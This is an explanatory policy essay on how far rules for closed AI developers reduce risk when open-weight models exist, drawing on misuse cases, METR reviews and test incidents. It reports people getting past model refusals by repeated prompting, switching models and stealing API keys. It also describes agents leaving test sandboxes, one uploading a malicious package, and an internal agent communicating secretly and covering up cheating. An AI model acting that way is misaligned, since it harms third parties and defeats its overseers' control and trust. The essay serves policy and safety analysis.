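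In one of the five cases, from May 2026, a filter on Claude blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, which had links to a military institute, aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, explains that the request came through an intermediary platform. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform sent it to other models with looser safeguards, which may or may not have been open-weight. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator later regained access under new identities.

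Switching took that user no effort because the software did it automatically. The operator still worked to regain access to Claude, which suggests that Claude offered something the less restricted models lacked, though that may have been for other work.

Another researcher, who was planning experiments on bird flu, ran into filters on Claude's more capable models and switched to weaker models. The work continued over several weeks and thousands of messages. The filters may still have lowered the expected harm, because the researcher got less capable help.

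People refused by one closed model sometimes turn to another. The Los Angeles Times article *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026) describes thieves who took 195 million identity records from nine Mexican government systems. Claude refused at first, and the group sent it more than 1,000 prompts to get past the refusals. When they had problems with Claude, they used ChatGPT for some tasks. OpenAI said its models had refused other requests from the group, and both OpenAI and Anthropic banned the accounts. Google also found that a China-linked group had tried to build an automated hacking tool with its closed model, Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

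The Mexican case suggests that a safeguard at one closed company is more effective if its rivals have it too. The easiest move for a refused user is to try another familiar chatbot. A rule covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would remove that option, even though it doesn't apply to open-weight models.

### Why steal access to Claude when DeepSeek is free?

An API key is a code that lets a program use a paid account, and criminals now steal these keys in large numbers. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organizations entirely on stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters used a key taken from one victim to attack others for about three weeks. Another group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

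Some of the appeal of stolen keys is unrelated to the quality of the model, because the victim pays the bill and the activity looks like the victim's own. But those benefits don't explain the search for an unreleased model, which suggests that at least one group wanted more capability than it could download.

But capability can't fully explain why these users stayed with Claude. The people in Anthropic's report misused Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, the company found no misuse of its stronger and more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models. In Anthropic's tests on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, open-weight models typically performed between Sonnet and the Mythos class. So for some tasks, these users could have downloaded a model at least as good as a Claude model they were misusing. Habit, convenience and ready-made software such as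 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, probably kept many of them using Claude.

One user in China, whom Anthropic believes to be a military-industrial researcher, used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The user also connected the software to a second, open model running on an internal network, so a replacement was already in place when Anthropic banned the user. The project lost whatever Claude did better, but it could probably continue.

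A provider's monitoring can catch only people who use that provider's models, which makes closed models look more popular with criminals than they are. Suppose 100 criminals use Claude and 100 others run downloaded models. If Anthropic catches 30 of the Claude users and outside investigators catch five people in each group, the public will hear of up to 35 cases involving Claude and only five involving downloaded models.

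The security firm CrowdStrike studied a small sample without that bias. Four hacking groups had left their AI systems exposed on web servers, so CrowdStrike could see which models they used between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED article, reports that they mostly used versions of Claude, with some DeepSeek models. The groups used several models partly to exploit differences in their safeguards. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports that cost also mattered and that the groups chose older versions in almost all cases.

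Four groups of hackers had access to DeepSeek's models but did most of their work with Claude. These groups were careless enough to expose their own servers, so they can't represent all hackers.

### Did the attackers run DeepSeek's models themselves?

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also sells access to models on its own servers, where it can monitor attackers and close their accounts.

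Reports of attacks using DeepSeek's models rarely make clear which kind of access the attacker had. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) covers the widest campaign. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports the findings of TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, on groups linked to the Chinese state. Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) describes a lone operator investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The table also includes two of CrowdStrike's four careless groups.

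| Attacker | Investigator | Models | Result | Downloaded or hosted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked group | CrowdStrike | Mainly DeepSeek, plus an unidentified commercial model | Targeted over 200 organizations; confirmed activity inside nine | Unknown |
| Spanish- and English-speaking group | CrowdStrike | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Broke into at least 15 organizations | Unknown |
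| Chinese-speaking group | CrowdStrike | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8; also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat | Broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia | Probably hosted |
| Chinese state-affiliated groups | TeamT5 | DeepSeek and other open models; sometimes Claude | More than doubled their attacks | Unknown |
| Lone operator in Zhuhai, China | Unit 42 | Mainly DeepSeek; trials of several others | Stole some data but fully compromised no target | Unknown |

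DeepSeek has used the name "DeepSeek Chat" for its hosted service, so the Chinese-speaking group probably used the model through that service. It is less clear whether VAPOR PANDA used a hosted model or ran one on its own machines. The group attacked targets in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. Its attack software, ARTEX, can connect to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains. People who run a model on their own machines often use the same interface, so this doesn't show which option the group chose.

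Price alone could explain why the group chose DeepSeek. ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. At the average cost per token in AISI's simulated network attack, those tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1,190 with Claude. The comparison is rough because nobody has said which DeepSeek model the group used. But such a difference would matter to a group with 200 targets even if Claude never refused its requests.

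TeamT5 offers the most direct testimony that safeguards push attackers towards open-weight models. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Western models are "highly sought-after" but that their safeguards take much more effort to bypass than DeepSeek's. By this account, Chinese hackers are settling for DeepSeek although they prefer Western models. They also value being able to customize DeepSeek's models, which hints that they run downloaded copies but doesn't prove it.

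The doubling of attacks calls for more caution. TeamT5 compared the groups' activity before and after they began giving routine tasks to AI, but new orders from Beijing could also have contributed to the increase. Attacks were already growing slowly. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which logged 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day on government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, a rise of about 10%. TeamT5 may be counting something quite different, but ordinary growth probably doesn't explain a doubling. Even if AI caused the whole increase, much of it might have happened with closed models if DeepSeek's hadn't existed.

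The operator in Zhuhai seems to have been comparing products, and there is no sign that a refusal led them to choose DeepSeek. They set up models from four other Chinese developers and briefly tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The DeepSeek agent's attempts to exploit software flaws failed, and the operator stole the data through a manual attack.

In other cases the model is unknown. In July an AI system compromised at least 85 accounts on Taiwanese government networks, and the Israeli firm Dream investigated but could not identify the model behind it. Lee also points out that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products. DeepSeek may be able to see attackers on its own service, but it does not tell outsiders how many there are or whether it stops them.

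Models without safeguards are easy to find. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the model's refusals. That figure measures only supply. The people who download these models include researchers and hobbyists, and nobody knows how many are criminals.

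### Sexual images, where older models are good enough

Faking a sexual image takes far less capability than breaking into a company. Open image models have been able to make these fakes since about 2022, so someone refused by a closed image generator can often get a similar result from an open one. A lag of a few months between closed and open models makes no difference when a model from several years ago is good enough.

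In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse images online, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. IWF analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The IWF warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where no company could detect them. Refusals by closed models do little to stop offenders who work this way.

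In 2025 the IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, compared with 13 the year before. These counts cover only what analysts find or receive in reports, so they exclude videos that offenders make and keep to themselves. They also don't show how many offenders had tried a closed model first.

Adults are also targets. In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. The figures show a large supply of specialized tools outside the closed companies, though one person may account for many downloads and some of the resulting images are not sexual.

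The case of Grok, the closed model built into the social network X, suggests that a careless closed model can add significant harm even when open models can already make such images. Around the start of 2026, users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group's definition included people in swimwear, so not all the images were illegal. Open models had offered the same ability for years, but it seems very unlikely that most of Grok's users had already gone to the trouble of installing one.

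X then restricted the feature. The estimate covers only the period before the restriction, so it doesn't show how many users gave up and how many went elsewhere. Those who went elsewhere may not have had to install anything, because "nudify" websites offer the same service in a browser. Many of these sites appear to run on open image models. In 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 of them and found that together they drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month.

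Restrictions on closed image generators therefore probably stop some abuse by people who act on impulse with an app they already have open. They do much less to stop someone willing to search for a specialized site, and almost nothing to stop a committed offender with a downloaded model.

### Who gives up and who carries on?

Logs from attackers' own computers are the best evidence on individual choices, because they record both a refusal and what the person tried next. The security group Cisco Talos recovered such logs from criminals who used coding assistants including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that they switched models when one refused. One operator abandoned a model partway through an operation and finished with an uncensored one. Because the logs come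 from users of commercial tools, they exclude criminals who only ever ran models on their own hardware.

Talos also found that safeguards "did not provide much protection". An attacker who can get past Claude's refusals has no reason to look for another model, so the apparent preference for Claude across the hacking cases may partly reflect weak safeguards. If Anthropic blocked more attackers, a larger share of them might switch. The switching rate measured today would then underestimate switching under a stricter rule.

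Attackers already seem to substitute one model for another within a single company. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with the heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models, while attackers kept using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. For someone blocked by a company's best model, the nearest substitute may be the same company's older one. A rule that covers only the newest closed models would still allow that switch.

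Professional criminals and state-linked groups probably switch most easily. Many already connect several models to the same attack software, and they have the skill to get good results from a weaker one. They might move from Claude to a DeepSeek model, but cost can still keep them from using the strongest open-weight model. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

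Novices depend much more than skilled users do on a model that does everything for them. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes a young man who got data from at least 14 companies even though his instructions to Claude were vague and full of typos. He failed to get past a refusal from Claude only once, when he tried to steal data from the accounts of one person and that person's family. Better safeguards could have stopped much more of what he did, and he would probably have struggled to set up a downloaded model and the software around it instead.

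Talos likewise found that skill largely determined what criminals got out of AI. Novices built things that worked but could not improve them. They could still do damage, and one eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Unskilled people can also use some open-weight models, since using one through a company's website is about as easy as using ChatGPT. Inexperienced users may stay away from these services mainly because they have never heard of them, and that could change quickly.

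There is the least evidence for biology, where even one user switching to an open model could matter most. In two of Anthropic's cases, users turned to weaker or more permissive models after being blocked. Someone who continued the same research on a downloaded model would leave no record with any provider, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

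## For which kinds of risk does governing closed developers matter most?

Rules for closed developers can do the most about dangers that can begin inside a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with a model that nobody outside has used. Misuse requires a model that will help and a person who wants to do harm, but these dangers can arise without such a person, so they don't depend on whether a criminal would pick Claude or DeepSeek. The rules can do less about dangers that start with whoever has a copy of the model.

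### Who could lose control first?

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer stop it. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, danielms (2026) argues that only the frontier companies are close to this. Most of all, danielms fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems until nobody can contain the result.

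According to danielms, today's open-weight models are not capable enough to start this process and cannot work unsupervised for long enough. Developers outside the frontier also lack the computing power for the experiments and training runs that AI research requires. The leading companies' internal models are far ahead of any model people can download, and the gap is probably widening. A government could therefore stop frontier development without banning open weights. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to favor this conclusion, but other people's evidence supports much of it.

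The importance of computing power was less obvious ten years ago. According to Astral Codex Ten, critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open assumed that advanced AI would be an algorithm that could leak, and that anyone with a copy could then become a rival laboratory. Today someone with a few servers can fine-tune a downloaded model but cannot train its successor. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, so American rules could reach most of the hardware that a runaway research process would need.

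Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. For misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic also considers its own use of the model more likely to lead to a catastrophe than outside use. Agents inside the company can work close to the training code and the weights, which customers cannot reach.

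For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, studied this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment" (*Progress Report*, 2026), which would be a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing. The word "minimal" matters because starting such a deployment is much easier than keeping it going against a company that is trying to shut it down.

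A rule that applies only when a company releases a model comes too late for this risk. The federal pre-release testing programme would miss an agent that went wrong during months of internal use. The SAFE AI draft would do better because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally.

### When AI speeds up AI research

METR's later work at Anthropic is the best evidence that the leading companies' internal models matter more than their public ones. From mid-August to late October, METR examined internal data and did about 15 interviews. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

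The main measurement was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with the company's progress only about doubling in speed. Either the informal Slack polls and interviews behind it exaggerate the gain, or employees spend much of their time on steps that AI doesn't speed up.

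People still run the process. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times in response to new data.

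The models behind this speed-up included three that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released when METR reported. Comparisons of public models can't measure how far ahead these three are. If a follower started five months behind and kept to the old pace while the leader moved twice as fast, the follower would be eight and a half months behind after a year. The lags between public models have not clearly grown like this, so followers may be speeding up too, or the extra lead may be in unreleased models.

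Developers behind the frontier use AI in their own engineering. Willison (2026) mentions in *Open letters about AI development* that Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a very small model built on its own architecture. That is far from automating a frontier laboratory, but it makes it harder to assume that the American companies will keep their lead permanently. Also, METR's figures cover only Anthropic.

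Regulators who rely on a company's own account of its progress may act too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had by July 15 carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and found that the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

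Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly because the details could show others how to go faster. That concern is fair when some of those others follow no rules. But a government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could see the evidence without making it public.

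### Do the followers bring the same danger later?

The word "immediate" in danielms' title limits the claim. If open-weight models keep improving, one will eventually match the internal models that worry METR now. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticizes forecasts in which one or two leading labs and their governments decide everything while capable open models spread in the background.

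Better alignment at the leading companies would not necessarily protect anyone from open-weight models. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* points out that users of an open-weight model could remove such training as easily as they could remove refusals. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that copies already released would also not benefit from later advances in safety.

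In a hypothetical example, a leading company and a follower each have a 10% chance of losing control of their AI when it reaches a certain level of ability, and the follower gets there six months later. If the two failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 19%. Rules that halve the leader's risk lower the total to 14.5%, even if the follower changes nothing. If the leader also uses the six months to develop safety methods that the follower adopts, and these halve the follower's risk too, the total falls to just under 10%. That is about twice the reduction from the rules alone.

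State-backed laboratories fit this argument less well because they can escape American rules without publishing anything. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral are mostly outside Washington's reach. If a foreign government kept its strongest model secret, no outsider would govern that closed model, and it would not appear in any published comparison. For loss of control, a developer's country therefore matters more than whether it publishes weights. The American share of computing power makes it less likely that a secret foreign model will lead, but only while that share lasts.

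Even so, there is a good reason to govern the leading companies first. Astral Codex Ten argues that society usually acts to prevent a disaster only after a smaller one has happened. That may be tolerable for hacking, which does visible damage long before it could bring down the internet. But a superintelligent system planning to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for a warning would be a mistake. This argument may be too pessimistic about today's weaker models, which gave several warnings in 2026.

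### The models that left their tests

Closed models from four American companies entered real outside systems during tests this year. Anthropic's cases are the best documented. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

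Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, which the company disclosed on July 30. The search missed a batch of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while preparing files for METR, and that batch contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

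Britain's AISI saw similar behaviour in its own tests, but the cause was different because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests.

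The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was an internal OpenAI model. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, the agents in that case communicated secretly on message boards, violated instructions and covered up cheating. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems, and Google confirmed that its Gemini models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

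People disagree about how to explain these incidents. Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but thinks software can do terrible damage without any. According to a critic's list that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked that back. Whichever explanation is right, disconnecting the network cable would have prevented the damage in the misconfigured tests.

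Open-weight models did not contribute to any of this, so a rule requiring developers and their contractors to isolate such tests would have been almost fully effective even with every open-weight model still available. The rule would also need to cover government testers, since one of the cases happened at AISI.

Accidents will happen at more places than the developers as more people run capable agents. A hospital that deploys a downloaded agent could suffer the same kind of accident, and nobody outside the hospital could search its logs as Anthropic searched its own. But each accident does its own harm, as each scam does, so an accident at the hospital would not cancel the benefit of preventing one at OpenAI.

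### How well do closed companies govern themselves?

Keeping the weights private lets a company control a model, but doesn't ensure that it will. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of how well Anthropic does this. METR's best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

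That is an uncomfortable basis for safety at a company whose models are improving twice as fast as before. Material that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions.

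Better testing alone may not fix this. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's incidents, a model made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as part of a test.

Voluntary commitments also leave gaps where loss of control would begin. In a list that thezvi quotes, Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic for abandoning its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He also objects that a separate compliance framework, which Anthropic wrote to supplement its main policy, has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by citing costly steps the company had taken, such as delaying Mythos and supporting export controls. Those steps are real, but they are voluntary, so the company can stop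 taking them.

### Misuse by experts and by everyone else

Governing closed developers matters for misuse because many attackers use their models first. In this year's cases, several attackers held Claude accounts or stole access to them. This contradicts Krikorian's claim that the people Amodei fears were never a laboratory's customers, so cutting off access would not affect them.

Rules for closed models restrain skilled groups less than other attackers, because skilled groups can improve open-weight models themselves. The programmer antirez warns that people with the right resources will train open-weight models further for hacking, while volunteers who maintain open-source software can't find all the flaws in it if restricted access programmes leave them out. Against skilled groups, the rules mostly give defenders more time, which helps those protecting software far more than those protecting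 against biological attacks.

Safeguards on popular closed services can stop many unskilled people. An Astral Codex Ten essay takes a fairly reassuring view of the remaining risk, even from biological weapons. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism incidents is zero. The essay argues that AI would make such attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should alarm governments into banning dangerous models before a large one was possible. It acknowledges that attempts are so rare that none might happen in between, which seriously weakens the argument. A ban would also leave downloaded copies in use, so the alarm would have to come before anyone published a model capable of the larger attack.

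### Concentration of power

A few companies, or a government that controls them, could use highly capable AI to gain economic or political power that nobody else could check. This risk also starts with the closed developers, but in this case open-weight models can help reduce it. Krikorian reports Mozilla's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the money. So most of the income that could pay for the next generation of models already goes to closed companies.

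On July 24, Microsoft, Nvidia and many other companies published a letter against restricting open weights, which OpenAI later signed. Willison quotes its warning that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." The letter also says that if there are only a few closed models, each is a single point of failure. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* makes a similar case for countries that rent their AI from abroad, since one foreign government could cut off their access overnight. The editorial notes that several signatories had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia, for example, has more customers if many small developers need chips.

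Governing closed developers can reduce this risk if the rules limit what companies may do with their strongest internal models and let outsiders see how companies use those models. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would increase it. An open-weight competitor does not undo the first kind of rule, and may make it less likely that any one company becomes too powerful to regulate.

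### Slowing only the leaders

Four days after the letter on open weights, employees of the leading AI companies published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and Willison counted 1,324 by August 2. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers.

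The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. The signers want society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). By contrast, danielms wants governments to stop frontier development now, and points to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause it.

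Both proposals concern the few developers with the strongest internal models. Neither would require anyone to withdraw an open-weight model, so OpenAI could sign the letter on open weights and still endorse pacing. The signers ask for government help because slowing down alone would put any of their employers at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if they cooperated.

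Support for slowing down grew after the letter, but the pace didn't drop. In September, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR, which was examining Anthropic's data at the time, found that the company was moving about twice as fast as before.

Followers limit how long a slowdown covering only the leaders could last. If the leaders stopped for a year and followers five months behind kept their pace, the followers would catch up in five months. A short slowdown could still give companies time to fix a containment failure or let inspectors in. A long one would have to include the Chinese laboratories, which is why the letter's request for an international effort matters.

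The table gives a judgement for each risk, assuming a follower that trails by several months and accepts no rules.

| Risk | Where it appears first | Does delay help? | How much does an ungoverned follower undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over a highly capable system | Inside the leading companies, before release, or in a secret state laboratory | Yes, if safety methods improve in the meantime | Little at first; potentially most of it once the follower reaches the same level |
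| Automated AI research | Inside companies with the strongest internal models and most computing power | Yes, it gives inspectors time to measure progress and intervene | Little while the follower lacks computing power |
| Large-scale accidents by agents | In closed developers' tests and internal use | Yes, developers can fix their containment and others can copy the fix | Adds its own accidents without cancelling those the rule prevents |
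| Misuse by skilled groups | On the strongest model they can get, often a closed one | Yes for software; rarely long enough for biology | Much of it, within months |
| Misuse by many unskilled people | On easy, popular services; for sexual images, also on open models | Somewhat, while open models are harder to use | Part of it; almost all for committed makers of sexual images |
| Concentration of power | In the companies with the best models and the governments that control them | Slowing the leaders may help; slowing only their rivals makes it worse | Little or nothing; an open-weight follower may reduce the risk |

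## What can still be governed when weights are public?

A developer that accepts no safety rules still depends on companies that have to follow some. Moonshot rents the computers it uses to train its Kimi models, and it prefers providers outside China. Most people who want to run Kimi K3 also have to rent computers, because few own enough specialized chips. Governments cannot recall the weights, but they can regulate the companies that rent out computers for training models before release and running them afterward.

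How far an open-weight model is "ungoverned" is therefore a matter of degree. The table follows one from training to use.

| Step | Who can act | What they can do | How the control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | Chip suppliers and data centres | Refuse customers, or serve them only under licence | Developers use chips they already have or buy Chinese ones |
| Improving it | Closed developers whose models others copy | Detect and block distillation | Developers find other training material |
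| Preparing the release | The developer | Filter the data, test the model, release it in stages or keep it closed | The developer chooses not to, and no law makes it |
| Distribution | Platforms such as Hugging Face | Remove dangerous versions and stop downloads | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Running the model | Cloud companies and model hosts | Check customers, filter requests and close accounts | Users move to another host or their own hardware |
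| Building a product | Application builders | Add filters and watch for accidents | Criminals use the model without the product |
| Use | The user, and the police | Obey the law, or enforce it | The police often arrive after the harm |

### Chips and rented computers

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent such chips in other countries. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, certain overseas data centres need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing it have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, and that the department will decide case by case.

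Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. If it lost all its overseas computing, the gap could stretch to a year or longer, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Suppose each new Kimi model is five months behind the best closed models on the day it comes out. Moonshot's newest model would then be eight months behind on average with six months between releases, and 11 months behind with a year between them.

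Defenders would gain those three months only if nobody else published a better model in the meantime. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, who combine Nvidia's chips with domestic ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. An attacker can download whichever model is best, so slowing Moonshot alone might achieve little.

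Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the new rule took effect. Like GLM-5.3, it builds on a model Z.ai already had. The existing model has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that Washington should abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. The November rule is too new to judge by that standard, and the reports of delays come from unnamed sources.

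### Can closed companies stop others from copying their models?

Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

So far the companies have done more about distillation than the government has. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. By mid-October the administration had not listed any over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic, meanwhile,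 had stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning.

These defences may already be working. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so when The Business Times published its report. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such safeguards will probably hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on computing power, because they rely on other models' answers for the updates they release between flagships.

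If that is right, a law requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to detect large-scale distillation could also hold back open-weight models, even though it would place no duty on Moonshot or Z.ai.

### What a model never learned

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so someone who removes the refusals can use it. A developer can instead leave the dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They compiled a list of terms from papers on sensitive topics and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. In the strictest version, they deleted all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents used in the last phase of training, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Filtering with the classifier took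 less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on all of it. To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, they tested the models on related but harmless questions. The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance in the harder of two test formats. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

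The filtered models also resisted further training on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps (each a small adjustment of the weights), using about 300 million tokens of text. They resisted it more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run more. They think obtaining good text would be harder, because producing the harmless data and tests they used cost more than $200,000. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a web search. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied information.

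Filtering seems to work better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which made training a 1.8-billion-parameter model about 7,000 times less efficient at building ability in the unwanted subject. The result is encouraging, but GLM-5.4 is more than 400 times as large as that model and more than 100 times as large as the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which a version of filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the details of the method evidently matter.

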